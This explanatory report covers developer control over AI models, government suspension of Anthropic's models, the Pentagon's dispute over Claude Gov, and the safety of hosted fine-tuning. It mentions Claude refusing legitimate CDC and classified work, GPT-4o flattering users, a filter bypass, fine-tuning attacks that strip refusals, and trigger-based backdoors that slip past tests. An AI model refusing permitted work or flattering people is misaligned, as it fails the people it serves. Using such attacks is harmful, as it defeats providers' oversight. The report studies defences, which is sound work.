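Besides filtering requests, a developer can vet the person or organisation making them. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses. It could remove medical text from the training data or turn away users who want the model for diagnosis.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to vetted defenders who would use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could prevent misuse. On 9 June it released two versions of the same newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strict filters, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer filters.

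A developer can offer one model at two levels of risk only while it controls the filters and the accounts. If Anthropic published the weights behind Fable 5, anyone could run the model without the filters and have something close to Mythos 5. Vetting customers also has weaknesses. Someone who steals a trusted partner's key gets that partner's access, and the developer can distinguish between customers only by using the information it has collected about them.

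Safeguards can also differ between a developer's website and its API, even for the same model. Suppose a developer uses a system prompt on its website to refer questions about polling places to an official source. A company that builds a voter-information service on the API gets the same model without that prompt. Its users may receive an outdated address instead of a link to the official source, so a good test result on the website would not show how well the company's service works.

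A deployer should therefore test the interface it will use, with its own system prompt, and ask the developer which protections are active there.

### Reversing an update and recalling a model

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The company changed the system prompt in one night, which reduced the worst of the behaviour, and then took about a day to restore the previous version. The faulty version had already been available to all users for a weekend, and a rollback does not help anyone who has already acted on an earlier answer.

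A government can also use a developer's control over access to its models. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

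The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. The company also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

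The models came back in stages. A Commerce Department letter first allowed Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July with the new cybersecurity filter.

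The recall of Fable 5 shows that a closed service can stop completely. Users had no copies of the model to keep running, but they would have if it had been published.

### The objection to central control

A developer that can cut off misusers can also cut off other customers, and it usually uses this power for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. On the same page, OpenAI announces the end of its self-serve fine-tuning. A pharmacy chain that has frozen the version it tested can therefore keep using it only until the developer's shutdown date, unless it can arrange to pay for dedicated capacity.

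Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research raise the more serious worry that a company can give worse answers to people who compete with it or study its products, and that they may be unable to find out. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, and critics got it changed within weeks of the model's release, but the affected users could not detect it from the answers alone.

Shevlane answered the charge of concentrated power by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. The June order casts doubt on that reply. Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern and that officials provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*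 reported the harsher criticism that the administration had created an arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing system, as well as the suspicion that the real motive was a feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The government's later framework for frontier models is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) notes in Lawfare that it is unclear which models the framework covers because the government has not published it. Customers outside the United States therefore cannot look up the conditions under which they might lose access.

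Outside control can replace a company's commercial interests with a government's political ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the rules are public and whether the company and its customers can see and contest the evidence, which they could barely do in June.

A deployer cannot remove this risk, but it can limit the damage from an interruption. The pharmacy chain could keep its prompts and test questions in its own systems and have a second model tested and ready. When Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer that had already tested its product on one of them could have switched the same evening.

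## Running a closed model in a customer's or another company's cloud

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it still controlled access to the model. A developer can give up much of that control without publishing the weights, by letting the model run on computers that someone else operates. That operator may then run the filters, store the conversations and decide when to install a new version.

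### Resale clouds, private installations and isolated networks

Large cloud companies resell other developers' models. Suppose the pharmacy chain already keeps its records with one of these companies and buys the invented medical assistant there instead of from the developer. The cloud company checks the account, runs the model and sends the bill, and the developer may never learn the chain's name. The agreement between the cloud company and the developer determines whether the developer's filters run there and whether anyone reviews the logs. A developer with a sought-after model can insist on its terms, as Anthropic does with its 30-day retention rule.

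Fixing a problem involves more people when a customer gets the model through a third company. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had to work with its partner companies and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

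A private installation serves a single customer, on the customer's own machines or in a closed-off part of a cloud. The developer supplies the weights and software, perhaps including filters, and the customer decides whether to let the developer connect to the installation. Without a connection, the filters can keep running, but they go out of date and the customer may be able to switch them off. The customer also has to keep the weights secret, since an administrator who can read the machine's storage or memory may be able to copy them. Encryption and specialised chips make copying harder.

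An isolated network has no internet connection. The developer delivers new versions as files, which the customer inspects before installing, and the developer gets logs only if the customer sends them. If the medical assistant ran on a hospital's isolated network, the developer could write a filter for the pounds-and-kilograms fault in a day, but the hospital could still be giving wrong doses weeks later because its staff hadn't finished testing the file.

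This table shows the likely defaults for each arrangement. Contracts can change many of these entries, so a buyer should confirm them in writing.

| Arrangement | Who runs the filters | Who can read the logs | Who approves updates | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale cloud | Cloud company, or the developer by agreement | Cloud company and customer, and the developer if the contract says so | Cloud company, with the customer choosing among the versions on offer | Withdraw a version or refuse a customer, if the cloud company cooperates |
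| Private installation | Customer, or the developer over a permitted connection | Customer | Customer | Send updates and receive alerts, if the customer allows the connection |
| Isolated network | Customer | Customer | Customer, after inspecting the file | Supply or withhold the next version |

### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

A legal dispute has made details of one such arrangement public. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic trained for national-security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court in Washington, says that ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that Claude Gov handles it better.

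Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov has a different version of each.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains this model, with different limits to suit national-security work |
| Runtime safeguards | They detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
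| Usage policy | More restrictions | Permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Anthropic gives each model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic responds to questions and requests but does not supervise the tests. Once the model is in use, it does not change. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same approval.

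Most of these facts come from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who has an obvious interest in them. But the Pentagon runs or oversees these systems and had a strong reason to contradict him, and the court found that the Pentagon had offered no evidence against his statement.

Anthropic controls training, and the Pentagon and its contractors control nearly every later stage. The two prohibitions in the usage policy are promises by the customer. If an analyst used Claude Gov to search through private information about thousands of Americans, the model might refuse, depending on its training and how the analyst phrased the task. The monitor might record a high score, but Anthropic would not learn about the score or any refusal.

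The developer would have to hear from somebody else how its model was being used. After the US operation in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its technology being used in this way. The Pentagon later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

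### OpenAI's agreement

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those two as well. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day.

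OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) describes a very different division of control. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety filters and can update them. It says this will let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its "red lines" on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI does not supply a version without safety training or install its models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone).

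If this description is accurate, OpenAI can enforce its limits in ways that Anthropic could not, by blocking requests as well as forbidding them. But almost all the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which was defending a controversial deal. In its account, OpenAI does not name the cloud host, say who keeps the logs or explain what its staff may do if they see a violation. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business, called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

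The contract allows the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes", with exceptions that are narrower than the red lines. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If policy stopped requiring human control for some weapon, this sentence would no longer stop the model from directing it independently. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the extracts it has published, only one Pentagon directive is dated, and no sentence excludes later changes.

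OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance two days after announcing its Pentagon deal. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave it open to dispute whether the ban covers surveillance that targets someone else but also picks up Americans. Such cases would be hard to filter, because a request to match two lists of names looks the same whether or not the search is legal.

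OpenAI's best technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. Such an agreement does exclude a drone that carries its own copy of the model and keeps working after losing its radio link. But a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, so preventing that depends on the filters and the contract.

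### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

After Anthropic refused the new terms, Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The four-page memo behind this decision came from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. In it, he warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later traced this accusation to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies wanting any such role and says it offered contract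 language ruling one out.

The government moved away from its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his next statement to the court discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was a "poisoned" update.

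In the Washington case, Michael still maintained that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. One possible way was through Anthropic engineers with security clearances working on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that the Pentagon would supervise their work.

The fear of a bad update is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic decides how to train each new model and nobody can read a model's weights to find out everything it will do. Tests can miss rare faults. If a fault appears at random in 1 of every 100,000 prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, and testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A saboteur could make the fault harder to find by tying it to a particular phrase, so that tests would miss it unless one of them contained that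 phrase.

But the same is true of any other supplier's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that the only factor specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company. Anthropic said that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

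A company that runs and updates a model's filters can interfere with the model while the military is using it. Michael feared that Anthropic had this power, yet the Pentagon accepted it in its agreement with OpenAI, at least by OpenAI's account. The technical ability to intervene therefore cannot have been the Pentagon's whole objection to Anthropic. One difference was that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had not.

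### What the courts have decided

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged them in different courts. As of late November 2026, it had won one case and lost the other.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Suspended the first designation and the president's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products |
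| 8 April | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Set aside the first designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers. When the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the two orders kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies.

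In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Judge Lin also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read that law as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She noted that, the day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

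The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law from 2018, which also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about the missing kill switch, the judges wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had similarly remarked at the hearing that AI three months from now would be totally different from today's.

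This part of the ruling could matter well beyond Anthropic. If a developer cannot monitor or stop its model, the only technical way it can enforce a limit is to train the model to refuse. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse a lawful task that the customer wants done could count as a national-security risk, even when the developer has been open about it.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, like the other acts the law lists. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors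 less certain of their legal position.

The Pentagon's case is easier to accept without the language about sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation does need to know whether the software will do the job. But the Pentagon could have met that need by switching to another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

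On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

### Enforcement and dependence

A supplier that can intervene can enforce its limits, but the customer has to depend on the supplier's judgment, staff and servers. Without that ability, the supplier has to rely on training and promises, though the customer is more independent. This conflict would remain even if the Pentagon and Anthropic trusted each other completely, because a supplier with the connection needed to stop an unlawful search could also stop a lawful one by mistake.

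A customer that holds a copy of the model is still not fully independent of the developer. Anthropic could not shut off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, yet Hegseth required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months while the military moved to something else. He had also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. A copy that is never updated still works, but it falls behind newer models, and the customer needs the developer to supply the next one.

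The two sides can reduce the conflict by deciding on each of the supplier's powers separately. For instance, OpenAI could change its filters only after the Pentagon had tested the change, with the previous version ready to restore. This would make the system more predictable for the Pentagon, but OpenAI could no longer close a newly discovered gap the same day. An agreement could therefore allow urgent changes for a few named dangers and require approval for the rest.

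Claude Gov's monitor already produces risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The Pentagon could send these scores, without the prompts, to an inspector who has security clearance and does not report to the people using the model. The inspector could then ask to see a suspicious case. This would help enforce the usage policy without letting Anthropic interrupt an operation, but only if the inspector were free to act on the scores.

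A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks should disclose those refusals to the customer. It can list the tasks the model will decline, supply the prompts it used to check this, and tell the customer when a new version behaves differently. The customer can then run the same prompts before installing the model. The two should also agree on exceptions in advance, so that the customer doesn't have to contact the developer during an emergency.

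A civilian buyer's choice depends largely on which failure would do more harm. A hospital whose doctors need answers during a network outage has good reason to want its own installation, but it must then pay someone to watch the logs and test updates. A company that opens the medical assistant to the public faces a greater risk from misuse and may prefer a supplier that can intervene. In either case, when a supplier says it prohibits some use of its model, the buyer should ask who would notice a violation and what that person could do about it.

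## Letting customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer decides part of what the model learns, including what it refuses, while the provider, which may be the developer or a cloud company, keeps the weights. In a private installation, by contrast, the customer runs a model that the developer trained. OpenAI launched its hosted fine-tuning service in August 2023. By the following April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it.

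### From upload to retirement

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants the medical assistant to answer in the chain's format and use its product names. The chain collects several thousand questions that its pharmacists have answered well and pairs each one with the answer the model should give. OpenAI divides the customer's work into four steps: building the dataset, uploading it, starting a training job and evaluating the result. The provider applies most of the safeguards between these steps.

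The provider first screens the customer's file, typically with another AI model that scores each example for harmful content. The provider can delete the flagged examples or reject the whole file. Training then adjusts the model to make the answers in the customer's examples more likely.

Microsoft fine-tunes models for customers by training an adapter with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million. LoRA keeps that grid fixed and trains two thin ones, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. Together, the thin grids hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the model for all its customers and load the right adapter for each request. If a customer's training goes wrong, the provider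 can undo it by deleting the adapter, which is a small file.

Some services instead accept a scoring rule, which they use as the reward in reinforcement learning. The chain might award a point for each correct dose. A careless rule can cause harm even if the file contains no harmful examples. If the chain also gave points for short answers, the assistant might stop asking for the patient's weight. The provider therefore has to inspect the rule as well as the questions.

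During or after training, the provider can add its own safety examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals. It then tests the finished model and decides whether to release it to the customer. The provider can run the released model behind the same filters and account checks as its other models.

| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The examples or the scoring rule | Which models customers may tune |
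| Screening | Corrections to a rejected file | The screen and the power to reject |
| Training | Some settings, such as the number of passes over the data | The weights and the training software |
| Safety examples | Nothing | Which examples to add, and how many |
| Testing | Its own tests of quality | Safety tests and the power to withhold the model |
| Serving | The system prompt, the tools and who can use the product | The filters and the computers |
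| Monitoring | Its own logs | Abuse reviews, limits and bans |
| Retirement | When to stop using the model | The date on which it shuts down |

Customers may learn about some of these checks only when the checks block their work. On OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained in late 2025 that the company had blocked their files as unsafe or that their finished models had failed safety tests. In May 2026 another customer reported training jobs that kept failing with internal errors at a test called "refusals_v3". These posts are good evidence that OpenAI screens files and tests finished models, but they show little about how well either check works.

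### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo a hosted model's safety training. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then no longer reliably refused harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training took five passes over the data and cost less than $0.20. Because the result concerns an old model and the checks OpenAI had at the time, a buyer cannot use it to judge how a current service would perform.

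Later work helps explain why so few examples were enough. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three open models on 300 harmful examples each. Afterwards the models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models still contained the information needed for a refusal, but it no longer reliably led to one.

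The damage also spread beyond the subject of the training data. Tian and colleagues trained one coding model on harmful examples about general topics, then tested whether it would still refuse to write malicious code. It complied with 92% to 98% of requests on three benchmarks, more than it did after training on harmful examples about code. A provider therefore cannot test only the refusals that seem related to the subject of a customer's file. If the pharmacy chain's file contains something harmful about medicines, the assistant may also become more willing to write malware.

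### Why screening cannot do the job alone

Suppose a customer uploads 100,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and the provider's screen catches 90% of the harmful ones. Ten get through, as many as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023 to undermine a model's safety training.

The comparison makes the screen look a little worse than it is, because those ten examples were the whole training file in 2023, and here they would be mixed with 99,900 harmless ones. But a provider can't rely on harmless examples to dilute the harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into a harmless dataset of database queries, the share of harmful test requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 1.5% to 96.7%. With a dataset of school mathematics problems, it rose to 93.6%.

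Out of 100 harmful examples, a screen that catches 99% would still let one through on average. For a 95% chance of catching all 100, the screen would need a catch rate of about 99.95%, assuming its misses are independent.

Counting the flags may be more useful than deleting the flagged examples. If the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, an honest file of 100,000 produces about 100 flags, give or take 10. The file with 100 harmful examples produces about 190. A provider that knows the normal rate would notice the difference and could reject the file or ask the customer about it. A file with only ten harmful examples would look normal, because they would add only about nine flags. A legitimate file from a poison-control centre would also produce far more flags than usual.

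A more basic limit of screening is that the harm may not be visible in the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples, which even a perfect screen would pass, weakened the safety training of some models.

Screening is still worth doing because it takes little effort, stops crude attempts, and gives the provider a reason to look at an account. But it only looks for possible causes of faults, and the provider can't list every cause. Testing the finished model and filtering its answers both address the model's behavior, whatever caused it.

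### Defences during and after training

Between the screen and the final test, the provider can change how the model is trained. Zhang and colleagues compared eight such changes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on the harmless database queries, so the comparison measures protection against accidental damage. The original model answered none of the harmful test requests, but after ordinary fine-tuning it answered 15.4% of them.

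| Defence | What the provider does | Harmful requests answered | Score on the customer's task | Extra computing, in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 0 |
| Vaccine | Disturbs the model during its original safety training, so that it withstands later changes better | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | Adds safety examples to the customer's training | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
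| Antidote | Removes weights that seem responsible for harmful answers | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | Adds safety examples that start with a secret phrase, which it later puts before users' requests | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | Limits how far training can change the first words of an answer | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | Resets some weights to their original values | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
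| STAR-DSS | Adjusts training piece by piece, using a safety signal for each piece of text | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| One-shot patch | Trains the finished model briefly on one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Lisa's version of the obvious defence of mixing in safety examples removed less than a quarter of the damage here. It also lowered performance by five points on the task the customer was paying for, so a customer might well prefer a provider that used no defence.

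The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. An algorithm picks one example from 256 candidates. The chosen example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The finished model then trains on that single example for ten passes. According to the team's analysis, harmful training and refusal training push the weights in nearly opposite directions, and both act mainly along a few dimensions, so a small push toward refusal can cancel a larger push toward harm.

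The patch also worked after deliberately harmful training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples and none after the patch. Mistral 7B fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 98.8% to 10.0%. Both of these models had answered slightly more harmful requests before the harmful training than they did after the patch. The patch restored roughly the safety that each model started with, so it won't make a model safe if it was unsafe to begin with.

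The method has also worked on a closed model through a hosted service. GPT-4.1 answered no harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless data, 12.4% afterward, and none after the patch. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so the team used ten here. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 86.40 to 86.38. With BackdoorAlign, GPT-4.1 still answered 3.9% of the harmful requests, and the knowledge score fell to 84.31.

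If ten examples can break a model's refusals and one can repair them, whether the model refuses depends heavily on who trains it last. A provider that hosts the model can always train it last, applying the repair after the customer's training and before anyone uses the model. But someone who has downloaded the weights can undo the repair by training them again.

Tian and colleagues intervene earlier, while the customer's training is running. In their method, SafeHold, the provider uses the same eight safety examples in every update. For each example, SafeHold pushes the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer back towards those of the original model. It also trains the model on the complete refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, models with SafeHold complied with harmful requests 72 percentage points less often, on average, than models with no defence. They wrongly refused only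 2.73% of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, and they did better on a coding test than the undefended models.

SafeHold reduced compliance by 24 to 71 points more than five earlier defences did, which implies that the best of the five reduced it by about 48 points and the worst by about one. The newest winners' results should be treated with caution too, because several of the earlier methods presumably looked good in the papers that introduced them, and because both winning teams chose the tests on which their own methods came first.

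In their survey, Li and colleagues tested defences from different stages under the same conditions. They found that a defence designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks aimed at another, and that its success depended on the model and that model's earlier safety training. Some attacks that worked on older models were much less effective on newer ones. A provider therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it offers a new base model, in case a defence no longer works or is no longer needed. Researchers have also defeated layered defences in tests.

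### Testing the result and filtering its answers

A fairly small test can catch widespread damage. GPT-4.1 answered 12.4% of harmful requests after its harmless training. A fine-tuned model with that rate has about a 1 in 750 chance of refusing all 50 harmful requests in a random test. Zhang and colleagues used two sets totaling 850 requests. Running both sets on 100,000 customers' models would produce 85 million answers, so software would have to do nearly all the grading.

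The grader also has to read each answer to the end. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples, then gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the answer began with a refusal but then gave harmful content. A test that looked for an apology in the first line would have passed this model.

A test will miss some faults unless it happens to contain the right words. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to behave badly only when a request contained a trigger. The model answered 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7% with it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see some damage but badly underestimate it.

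This is why the provider also needs filters while the model is in use. An output filter can catch a triggered answer that the test never provoked. The customer's training also cannot weaken a filter that is separate from the model. This is less certain for a probe, the kind of filter in Anthropic's 2026 system that reads the model's internal numbers, because fine-tuning changes those numbers. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that probes could still work on a damaged model, but the researchers trained a new probe for each version. A provider with thousands of customers' models would have to do the same or show that a shared probe is good enough.

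Filters cover only the dangers their makers had in mind, so one built to stop weapons instructions will not catch the assistant confusing pounds with kilograms. Because the pharmacy chain has changed the model, it has to repeat the dose tests itself and check the assistant's doses against its own table of limits.

If a harmful model gets through, the provider knows which account trained it and usually still has the training data. It can disable that model without affecting other customers, search the account's records, and add the missed examples to its data filter.

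### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is now closing the service that Qi and colleagues tested. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI first gave its remaining customers until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that it has since brought the date forward to 15 December 2026. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

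Many customers will soon lose their fine-tuned models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions in its API on 14 January 2027, along with the fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a month. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice instead of the six it promises, and that customers will have no OpenAI model left on which to repeat their training.

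Training with a scoring rule seems to have ended earlier. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote in May that o4-mini was the only model available for this kind of training. OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for removal on 23 October. The same customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. Another replied that the fine-tuned model would end with the base model.

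OpenAI gave customers a commercial and technical reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety. One forum user guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, but offered no evidence. Without better evidence, we shouldn't conclude from the withdrawal that OpenAI considers hosted fine-tuning too dangerous to offer.

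It could make the use of AI models safer or less safe. A customer that returns to prompting will use a model that OpenAI has trained and tested, with no later training to weaken its refusals. But Sawers notes that teams can still fine-tune open models, and if they do so on their own machines, no provider screens the data or tests the result. He also quotes Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, who thinks a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

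A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model can keep the materials it used, though not the model itself. If the pharmacy chain has stored its examples, scoring rule and dose tests, it can try them on another provider's model. It will need a new safety test, because a dataset that did little harm to one model may do more to another.

### Other providers, and who gets the weights

Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning in May 2026, according to Sawers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, listed the models customers could tune. Google's cloud offered five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Amazon's Bedrock service offered Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. The institute recorded safety measures in both services. Providers often add and retire models, so a buyer should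 check the current list.

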